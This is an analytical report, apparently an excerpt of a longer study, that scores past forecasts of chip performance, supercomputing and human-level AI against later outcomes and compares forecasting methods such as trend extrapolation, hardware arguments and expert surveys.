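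P = α × C × V² × f

Here α is the share of transistors that switch in each cycle, C is the capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed in cycles per second. Suppose engineers make transistors 30% shorter and narrower, so that twice as many fit on a chip. C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values and f rises by 40%. Each transistor then needs 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48 times as much power, so the whole chip needs no more than before. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

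In the 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage at that rate, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With V unchanged, each transistor in the example needs 0.98 times its old power, so a chip with twice as many transistors needs almost twice the power. Around 2005, clock speeds levelled off at about 3 gigahertz, because faster chips would have produced too much heat. Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only if programmers can divide the work among them.

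### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

Makers of graphics chips already had a task that was easy to divide. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and each pixel needs roughly the same arithmetic. Jensen Huang, who runs the graphics chip company Nvidia, estimated in *The GPU Computing Tipping Point* (2009) that this took 500 billion operations a second, when a good ordinary processor could do at most 96 billion. The graphics chip he presented had 240 small cores.

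A layer of a neural network has the same structure. If 1,000 units each take 1,000 inputs, the layer needs a million multiplications, which can all be done at the same time. Training also uses the same weights for many examples. This saves energy because, by Dally's figures, fetching a number from outside the chip in 2009 took about 20 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained large networks up to 70 times as fast on a graphics chip as on an ordinary processor with two cores. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. The comparison slightly overstates the graphics chip's advantage, since processors with four cores were already on sale. The result was still a clear early sign of how much graphics chips could matter, three years before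 AlexNet. Yet Ng's 2012 cat experiment used ordinary processors, perhaps because its network was too large for one graphics card's memory.

### The exaflop machine

In 2007 DARPA asked what it would take to build, by 2015, a computer that could do 10¹⁸ operations a second (one exaflop) on 20 megawatts of power. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led the study, which appeared in September 2008. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) lists the study group's 22 members. Most worked for universities or the government, but one each came from Intel, IBM, Cray, Micron and Hewlett-Packard.

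A power budget of 20 megawatts for 10¹⁸ operations a second allows 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) gives the figures the group compared with this budget.

| | Picojoules per operation | Power for one exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's limit | 20 | 20 MW |
| Arithmetic alone, at the time of the study | 70 | 70 MW |
| Arithmetic alone, expected within a decade | 5–10 | 5–10 MW |
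| Arithmetic and moving data, conventional design of 2015 | 1,000–10,000 | 1,000–10,000 MW |
| The group's best design for 2015 | 67 | 67 MW |

Kogge expected the arithmetic to fit within the limit, but not the movement of numbers between chips, boards and racks. He also expected programmers to have trouble keeping 160 million cores busy, since real programs typically used only 5 to 10% of a supercomputer's peak speed. He concluded that an exaflop machine could not be built by 2015 and would take "a decade or more" of coordinated work.

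According to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), the Frontier machine in Tennessee reached 1.102 exaflops in May 2022, eleven years after Kogge's article. It did 52.23 billion operations per second per watt, or about 21 megawatts in total and 19 picojoules per operation. The group got both the date and the main obstacle right, but Kogge's warning that such a machine "might not be possible anytime in the foreseeable future" was too pessimistic.

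Many others were more hopeful. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* treated delivery of an exascale machine in 2018 as a design constraint. Simple extrapolation gave 2019, the date Modha had used. The theoretical peak speed of the world's fastest machine passed 10¹² operations a second in 1997 and 10¹⁵ in 2008, so at the same rate it would reach 10¹⁸ eleven years later.

Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory bet Thomas Lippert, who ran a German supercomputing centre, that by November 2019 no machine would lead the TOP500 list with a measured speed above one exaflop, as Simon recounts in *Horst Simon* (Bashor, 2014). In June 2011 they doubled the stakes to $2,000 or €2,000, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. The terms were unusually precise, and Simon won the bet.

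Simon's prediction held up better than his reasons for it. He said that recent gains in power efficiency were a one-time benefit of switching to new kinds of chip, and that "we're maxed out". He said the best machines used one or two megawatts per 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Frontier needed 50 to 100 times less power for the same speed. He also offered to bet that all ten of the fastest machines would use accelerators, such as graphics chips, by 2015. Not all of them did, and TOP500 (2026) reports that the fastest machine of June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, uses only ordinary processors.

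### Nvidia's forecasts

In August 2009 bit-tech's *Nvidia predicts 570x GPU performance boost* (2009) reported that Huang expected graphics chips to become 570 times as fast in six years. That is a misreading. Huang's slide compares an ordinary processor working alone, which he expected to become 1.2⁶ ≈ 3 times as fast by 2015, with a processor and a graphics chip working together:

50 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 570

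The forecast for the graphics chip itself is the 1.5⁶, or about elevenfold. The 50 is the advantage that a program could already get in 2009 by using one. It apparently comes from an earlier slide, which assumes that 99% of a program's work can run in parallel and that the graphics chip does this part 100 times as fast. The speedup is then

1 / (0.01 + 0.99/100) ≈ 50

If only 90% of the work can run in parallel, the speedup falls to 9. Multiplying by 1.5⁶ is also wrong, because Huang assumed that 1% of the work would still run on the ordinary processor, which would become only three times as fast. Correcting for this gives a total speedup of about 240, not 570.

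Huang's forecast of an elevenfold increase was too optimistic by roughly a year. Nvidia's fastest chips did about 1 trillion single-precision operations a second in 2009, about 7 trillion in 2015 and about 10 trillion in 2016.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was further off. In 2009 he predicted chips with 20 teraflops and about 5,000 cores by 2015, according to VizWorld. That was about three times the speed Nvidia achieved. For 2017 he sketched a 40-teraflop chip that would use 300 watts, including its memory. The V100, which Nvidia launched that year with the same power limit, reached about 15 teraflops.

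Dally had also worked out the 67-megawatt design for the DARPA study, while still at Stanford. His sketch for Nvidia a year later implied about 16 megawatts per exaflop at the same precision, with a deadline only two years after the study's. He labelled it a projection from Moore's law, not a commitment by the company. Still, the difference between the two estimates is a good reason to read a chip seller's forecast partly as an advertisement.

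But the V100 also had circuits just for multiplying small blocks of numbers at low precision, and these reached about 120 teraflops. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so for them the chip was three times as fast as Dally had predicted.

### Dark silicon

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked how much more performance designers could gain by adding cores. Four of the five researchers worked at universities and one at Microsoft. They combined the chip industry's roadmap for transistors with data from 152 real processors and a set of highly parallel test programs, then searched for the best possible design for each transistor generation on the roadmap.

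*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011) predicted that by 2024 chips would run common parallel programs only 7.9 times as fast on average, whereas doubling speed with each of five generations would have made them 32 times as fast. It also predicted that "dark silicon", which MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013) defines as the fraction of a chip that has to stay switched off at all times to limit power, would grow from 21% in 2012 to more than half by 2024.

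These percentages are hard to check, because chip makers rarely publish such figures and can run the whole chip more slowly instead of leaving part of it unpowered. Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar (2011) argued in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* that designers did not have to accept dark silicon. The industry roadmap was also too optimistic about clock speeds. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues calculated that it implied a fourfold increase by 2021, to over 12 gigahertz, and no ordinary processor came close to that speed.

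NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that its chips became 1,000 times as fast at running trained neural networks within a decade. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 2011 forecast, because Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues were predicting the performance of general-purpose cores. They wrote that anything better would need "radical microarchitectural innovations", and NVIDIA credits its gain to new designs as well as smaller transistors. The 2011 forecast was probably right about the limit on general-purpose cores, but that limit mattered less for AI than for most other software.

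| Forecast | Made by | Sold chips? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: no exaflop on 20 MW by 2015 | Kogge's group | 5 of 22 worked for hardware makers | correct |
| 2010–2011: an exaflop by 2019 | Lippert | no | date error −3 |
| 2010–2011: no exaflop by 2019 | Simon | no | correct |
| 2009: graphics chips 11 times as fast by 2015 | Huang | yes | about 7 times |
| 2009: 40 teraflops per chip in 2017 | Dally | yes | about 15 |
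| 2011: processors 7.9 times as fast by 2024 | Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | no | not directly testable |

Both chip sellers were too optimistic, but two people from one company are too few to show a pattern. Their errors were small compared with those in forecasts about AI. Even Dally's speed forecasts were off by only a factor of three.

### Where did 300,000 times more computation come from?

None of these forecasters tried to predict how much computing anyone would buy to train one neural network. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) discusses an OpenAI estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months. It grew 300,000-fold in about six years, from AlexNet (2012) to AlphaGo Zero (2017), the version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself. At that rate, 300,000-fold growth takes 5.3 years, which fits the two systems' dates.

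The growth has two parts:

growth in computation = growth in spending × fall in the price of an operation

According to Carey, the price fell tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but more recently only tenfold every 12 years.

| Price falls tenfold every | Growth from cheaper computing | Growth from larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 21-fold | 14,000-fold |
| 12 years | 2.8-fold | 110,000-fold |

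Larger budgets therefore account for most of the growth at either rate. Carey estimates that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost around $3 million. As a rough check, dividing this by the growth in budgets gives $30 to $200 for AlexNet, which is plausible for using two gaming cards for six days.

Spending more on chips helps only if many of them can work on one network. This was fairly easy for AlphaGo Zero, because different chips could play separate games. For other networks, each chip can process different examples, and the program then combines the resulting adjustments to the network. A forecaster who looked only at the speed of one chip would have missed the gains from using many at once.

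The trend depended on rising spending, so it could not continue indefinitely. Carey calculated that training costs were rising about tenfold every year or so, and that even the largest technology companies could sustain this for at most four or five years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident, and told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five years. It slowed much sooner. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about twice as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero. If computation had kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would have taken more than 500 times as much.

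### Better algorithms

Researchers also learned to get more out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that takes 600 chips this year takes about 100 next year. By Carey's two rates, the price of computing falls by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.8 a year.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so computation for these models grew at most 2.6-fold a year over six years. That is well below sixfold a year, which supports Kaplan's claim. The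 balance between algorithms and computation was different from 2012 to 2017, when computation grew about elevenfold a year.

These figures separate algorithms from computing too cleanly. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so more chips contribute to algorithmic progress as well. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

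### A perfect forecast from 2010

An accurate 2010 forecast of chip speeds in 2020 would have had to specify the kind of operation. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, did about 20 trillion single-precision operations a second, 12 times as many as the company's best gaming card of late 2010. At the lower precision that neural networks use, it did about 310 trillion, or 200 times as many as the 2010 card did at single precision.

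AlexNet was trained on two of those 2010 cards for six days. Two A100s could have done 12 to 200 times as much computation in the same time. Training GPT-3 took about 600,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. The remaining factor of 3,000 to 50,000 came mainly from using far more chips for longer. The forecast would not have predicted that increase or better algorithms.

A hardware forecast would not have revealed what the computing would be used for. Huang's 2009 slides list speedups for eight applications, from quantum chemistry to astrophysics, none of them machine learning. His later *Accelerating AI with GPUs* presented deep learning as a new kind of software that needed a new kind of computing.

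Knowing the amount of computation would not have been enough to predict a system's abilities either. By Carey's figures, training AlphaGo Zero took about nine times as much computation as eighteen years of human thought would take by Moravec's estimate, but the trained system could only play Go.

The forecast would have been most useful to someone who already had a reason to believe in large neural networks. They could have combined it with the results of Raina, Madhavan and Ng to predict that training a network with 100 million weights, which took a day in 2009, would take about an hour on one chip in 2020.

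## Human-level AI: surveys and personal forecasts of 2009 to 2013

Researchers couldn't tell from future chip speeds when a machine would match a person across the full range of abilities, so several of them asked experts for a date. Most of those dates are still in the future. As of December 2026, no machine can do most human jobs, and even the people who run AI laboratories think human-level AI is still to come. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that the head of Google DeepMind expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. But machines have passed some milestones along the way, and we can also check some of the reasoning behind the forecasts against later events.

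### Three surveys

AGI-09 was a conference in Washington in March 2009 for people who wanted to build machines with general intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 participants, 17 of whom were doing AI research. The participants were asked when a machine would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (about nine years old), do Nobel-quality science, and become superhuman.

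*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of people at a conference held by the authors' Oxford institute in January 2011. Only eight of the 35 respondents worked mainly in AI or robotics. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity or social skills.

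In the largest survey, which ran from November 2012 to May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups about a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it put some people off.

All three surveys asked for the years by which the event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. These are the median answers.

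| Survey | Replies | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | 21 | Third-grade problems | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | 21 | Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 | 21 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 (about 41%) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 (31%) | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

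Forecasts were latest for the strictest definition of human-level AI, but different people answered each survey, so the table can't show how much the wording mattered. A vote at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary gives a better idea of its effect. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. On the same day, only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine.

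### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom's four groups differed in their interests and in how willing they were to reply.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
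| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

The last column gives the estimated probability that, once a machine can do most professions, machines will greatly surpass people within 30 years.

The overall 50% date of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, partly because its members were the most willing to answer. Answers about superintelligence differed much more between groups than these dates did. A review hosted by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, similarly criticizes most surveys of this kind because their respondents were mainly enthusiasts, people outside AI, or people not chosen by an objective rule.

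Non-response could matter even more. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". To check whether other sceptics had also stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three replies. One philosophy participant's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 55 years later than that group's median, while two of the most cited authors gave dates about 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to settle the question.

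The published 90% date is also too early to represent all respondents, because it leaves out the 28 who answered "never". Counting those answers as later than any year would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the years given, which is after 2075.

Some respondents probably didn't think very hard about their answers. About 30 ticked a box to indicate that no method would ever contribute to human-level AI, yet only two answered "never" to the question of when it would have a 10% chance of existing.

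### What can be scored so far

The median respondent in the largest survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022. It didn't happen, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.01. This is a good score but weak evidence of skill, since anyone who thought human-level AI was impossible would have scored a perfect zero. The 50% and 90% dates in all three surveys are still in the future, except those for the AGI-09 milestones.

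| AGI-09 milestone | 50% date | Best date for the event | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade problems | 2030 | by 2025 | at least +5 |
| Turing test | 2040 | 2025 or 2026 | +15 or +14 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | arguably 2026 | +19, if so |

Language models could certainly solve third-grade problems by 2025, when researchers were already testing them on Humanity's Last Exam. The date when AI passed the Turing test depends on how long the test has to be. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that the organisers told participants who asked about the length to assume a one-hour test, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Jones and Bergen's 2025 test lasted five minutes. The Finnish experiment of May 2026 had no time limit, and its judges did no better than chance.

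Some respondents made good forecasts that the median doesn't reflect. In a 2010 blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, one respondent read the survey's chart as showing that 42% expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, and they were right.

The science milestone is the hardest to judge. By Elhefnawy's (2010) count, a third of respondents expected Nobel-quality science from AI by the 2020s. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and someone who thinks the milestone requires laboratory work could reasonably say it has not been met.

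If the table's dates are right, the median forecasts put the three milestones in the correct order, though individual respondents disagreed about the order. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine doing science wouldn't have to hide its superiority. Another accurately warned that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

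Sandberg and Bostrom's survey included one short-term question, the probability that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5% and Watson won, which gives a Brier score of 0.13, better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The respondents' individual scores averaged at least 0.16, because their mean probability was only 60%. However, forecasting a quiz result a month ahead is very different from forecasting a technology decades ahead.

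They also asked what milestone would indicate that human-level AI was less than five years away. One respondent named the Turing test or a simulated primate brain, and another's list included AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. If machines met the first condition in 2025 and the second in 2026, these forecasts imply human-level AI by 2030 and 2031, respectively.

The surveys were less accurate about how AI would advance. Most AGI-09 respondents thought that an extra $100 billion a year (some forms said $1 billion by mistake) would bring the milestones forward by only a few years. Many said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought the money would slow progress. The respondent with the blog thought a well-designed project could almost certainly reach human level in ten years for $2 billion to $4 billion. Larger budgets increased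 the computing used in the biggest training runs at least 14,000-fold between 2012 and 2017, and much of what AI can now do came from training on that scale.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents pick as many research approaches as they found promising. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40% and large data sets 36%, although all four polls took place after AlexNet's victory in October 2012. Whole-brain simulation got 46% in the AGI group and no votes from the most cited authors.

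### Hanson's measure of progress

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson asked researchers with twenty years in a subfield how much of the distance to human-level abilities it had covered in that time. Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked about the past rather than for a forecast because he thought researchers could judge the past better. To stop them from counting only the successes, he asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier.

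His own answer for research on probability was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration, and a few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. If T is the number of years so far and f is the share of the distance covered, then

years left = T × (1 − f) / f

If a field had come 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same rate. If it had come 5% of the way, the rest would take 380. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

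He kept adding answers until 2017, and they ranged from less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand to well past human level for constraint satisfaction problems such as timetabling. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the formula to all of them and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation with a broader survey from 2016 gave 36 years.

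The formula assumes that the field covers the same distance every year. If a quantity instead doubles every three years and has reached 5% of its target, it needs only 4.3 more doublings, or 13 years, where the formula gives 380 years. Researchers should have noticed growth like that, because half the progress would have come in the last three years, but in 2012 Hanson's respondents said there was no acceleration. They may well have been right about the previous two decades.

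But a steady pace in those decades had depended on rapidly growing computing power. The fastest supercomputers sped up about 1,000-fold every eleven years. Continuing that for 380 years would multiply their speed by about 10¹⁰⁴, which is physically impossible. So Hanson's figure isn't the simple extrapolation of the past that it appears to be.

Language gives the clearest test. In 2013 Claire Cardie, a specialist in the field, estimated that twenty years of progress had covered 20% of the distance to human level. At that rate, programs would be about a third of the way there in 2026 and would reach human level in 2093. Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implies only 15% by 2026. Yet in 2025, questioners in five-minute conversations picked a language model as the human more often than they picked the real person. Conversation is only part of language, but a program 15% or even 33% of the way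 to human level should not have been able to do this.

Hanson's own list shows the rate changing. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but three of the five new respondents in 2015 and 2016 did, and they dated it to the preceding few years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that the AI boom looked no different from earlier ones. That was a sensible starting point, given how many booms had faded, but it gave too little weight to results that earlier booms had not produced.

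His conclusion is still unresolved, because "at least a century" from 2012 means 2112 or later. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, the date error will be at least +82 years.

### Legg's forecast of 2025 to 2028

Shane Legg published *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) while studying machine learning and neuroscience at University College London, a year before he helped found DeepMind. For ten years he had predicted that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025, and he now gave a probability distribution. The most likely year was still 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) put only "2025!" in its headline but reported the whole range.

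Legg based the forecast on hardware and two research programmes. He expected supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, after which the main problem would be finding the right algorithms. Neuroscientists told him they would understand how the brain learns from reward (reinforcement learning) within ten years. The cortex was harder to understand, but he guessed that within a decade deep belief networks (stacks of layers that learn without labels) and similar methods would be good enough to replace it in a machine.

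The hardware forecast has a date error of −2, since Frontier reached that speed in 2022. Legg's guess about the cortex was impressive for 2009. He wanted models that learn patterns over time, at several levels, and can generate new ones, which fairly describes a large language model. He was wrong about the particular techniques, since language models don't use deep belief networks. Reinforcement learning did become important, in AlphaGo and in training chatbots, but engineers didn't need to understand the brain's version first.

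Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports two more forecasts from a talk Legg gave that October. Legg expected desktop computers with a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second) to be widely available by the early 2020s. This was too optimistic at ordinary precision, since even Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had only a fiftieth of that speed, though it had nearly a third at low precision. He also predicted, correctly, that nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make human-level AI safe.

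Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected that 90% confidence in an eighteen-year window needed a good explanation of why other experts, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. In a 2011 interview he gave more weight to later dates, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

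At the end of 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, and kept the most likely year of 2025 and the mean of 2028. Counting from the start of 2012, these are 13 and 16 years away. For a log-normal distribution, this fixes the median:

median = (13 × 16²)^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years

Legg therefore gave human-level AI about an even chance of existing by the end of 2026. It doesn't, so his Brier score is 0.25, as it would be for any 50% forecast. Drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey gives about 19% by 2026, for a score of 0.04. The survey has the better (lower) score so far, but if human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg's forecast will have been much closer.

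Legg also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned. DeepMind's Gato of 2022 came close. It was a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, but it couldn't hear. If Gato counts, the date error is −3 years. Legg's own company built Gato, so his forecast partly reflected his plans.

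The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg now gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. His forecast has barely changed in over a decade if "roughly human level" in 2009 meant minimal AGI, but it has slipped to between 2031 and 2034 if the phrase meant full AGI.

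### Always twenty years away?

In 2009, Legg forecast AGI in 16 to 19 years, which fits the common claim that human-level AI is always predicted to be a few decades away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this claim on their 95 dated predictions. They found that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts seemed to predict no better than non-experts. They also found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

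The spreadsheet mistake that Grace reported undermines the comparison of experts with non-experts, which would have been weak evidence anyway. With groups this small, a gap of five percentage points has a margin of error of about twenty points, so a considerable difference between the groups could have gone undetected. The failed predictions are also a poor comparison, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its author had chosen a fairly early date.

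The way the database grew also made past experts seem to agree more than they did. It counted the 1970s poll of 67 computer scientists as a single prediction. Müller and Bostrom print the poll's results as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 44 of 62 expected to wait fifty years or more, and 18 chose twenty years or less. AI Impacts removed this poll from its revised version to analyse public statements separately, and also removed duplicates and entries collected in a way that favoured early dates. In its own review, AI Impacts found weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

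Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the database. People can estimate how long a task will take if it needs only work and money, but not if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved. Forecasters who said that AI would arrive once computers were fast enough had usually not shown that it could be built without new ideas.

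Forecasts that cluster around twenty years ahead aren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who answered "16 to 25 years" in 1970 was wrong, but the same answer in 2012 means 2028 to 2037 and could still prove right.

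## Which kinds of reasoning did well and which did badly

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be judged yet, but enough of the narrower predictions can be to compare the reasoning behind them. In the table, "trend" means extending machines' past performance on a task, and "hardware" means extending the growth of computing power. "Brain" means arguing from the brain's size, speed or structure. "Missing parts" means listing what machines lack and concluding that success is far off. A dash in the last column means the forecaster named no AI method or the claim didn't depend on one.

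| Forecaster and year | Claim | Reasoning | Date error or status | Method foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2007 | Brute-force Go machine of world-champion level by 2017 | Hardware, current method | Another kind of program met the deadline | No |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Go programs pass the best players about 2015 | Trend | −1 | – |
| Coulom, 2014 | The same, about 2024 | None given | +8 | – |
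| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014 | Refined Monte Carlo search eventually matches the best players | Current method | Came true, no date | Partly |
| Levy, before 2016 | World-champion Go program about 2035 | Missing parts | +19 | No |
| Karpathy, 2011 | Programs reach around 85–90% on CIFAR-10 | Current method, lack of data | Wrong by 2014 | No |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Understanding a funny photograph is "very, very far" off | Missing parts | Too vague to date | No |
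| Three Berkeley researchers, 2014 | Convolutional features quickly replace engineered ones | Recent results | Correct, timing vague | Yes |
| Efros, 2014 | Pre-training without labels matches R-CNN within a year | A guess about why R-CNN worked | −4 | In outline |
| Speech researchers, 2009 | Recognition matches the average transcriber in 2035 | Survey | +19 or +13 | No |
| Speech researchers, 2009 | Translating telephones in 2040 | Survey | +26 | – |
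| Speech researchers, 1997 | Booking flights by voice is the norm by 2007 | Survey | At best −19 | – |
| Halevy and colleagues, 2009 | Unlabelled text yields high-quality language models | Past gains from more data | Correct, no date | Partly |
| Church, 2011 | Language programs return to richer linguistic structure | Cycle, missing parts | Wrong | No |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Hand-written knowledge is the likeliest way to pass the Winograd test | Missing parts | Wrong by 2019 | No |
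| DiCarlo and colleagues, 2012 | The brain recognises objects through a short chain of stages | Brain (structure) | Fits the networks of 2014, no date | Partly |
| Moravec, 2008 | Robots with lizard-like minds do household chores by 2010 | Brain (computing power) | Failed | No |
| Markram, 2009 | Working artificial human brain by 2019 | Brain (simulation) | At best −7 | No |
| Modha, 2009 | A computer fast enough for a human-scale simulation by 2019 | Hardware | −3 | – |
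| Kogge's group, 2008 | No exaflop on 20 megawatts by 2015 | Engineering estimate | Correct | – |
| Huang, 2009 | Graphics chips 11 times as fast by 2015 | Hardware | About 7 times | – |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | Hardware, brain | Open | Partly |
| Hanson, 2012 | Human-level AI at least a century away | Trend in experts' estimates | Open | – |

Some of these labels are debatable. Few forecasters set out their reasoning in full, and the speech surveys recorded dates with hardly any reasons.

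### Extending a trend

Yamashita's forecast for Go, which extrapolated a trend, was one year too early, the smallest error of any forecast that named a single year. Extrapolating a trend doesn't require knowing where the next improvement will come from, only assuming that people will keep finding improvements about as fast as before. The three decades of Go results that Grace measured already included one big surprise, the switch to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006.

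Extrapolating a trend requires a long enough record, though. Extending the fall in Switchboard error rates between 1995 and 2000 gives a date of 2007 for human accuracy, nine years too early. Using the average rate of improvement from 1995 to 2015 gives 2018, two years too late, but error rates were already close to human level by 2015, which made the date easier to predict.

The forecaster also needs a scale that measures both people and machines. In Go, handicap stones provided one. Hanson had only researchers' rough estimates of how far they had come, and an answer of 5% instead of 10% doubled the predicted wait.

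Larger studies also favour extrapolation for dates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate. Expert forecasts had the best record on whether the event happened at all, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Experts may have done well partly because they chose safer events to predict.

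Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of energy costs against actual 2019 costs. Statistical models came closer than experts did, and the models' ranges contained the true cost more often. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology.

### Lists of missing parts

The lists by Karpathy, Levesque and Church were mostly accurate. The mistake, as with Karpathy's photograph, was assuming that each item needed its own solution.

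That assumption greatly changes the odds. Suppose a task requires ten abilities, and each has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten is 1 in 1,024. If one training method supplies either all of them or none, the chance is 50%. Training on large amounts of text was much closer to the second case. Levy's argument about Go had the same weakness, though the only missing part was a master's judgement.

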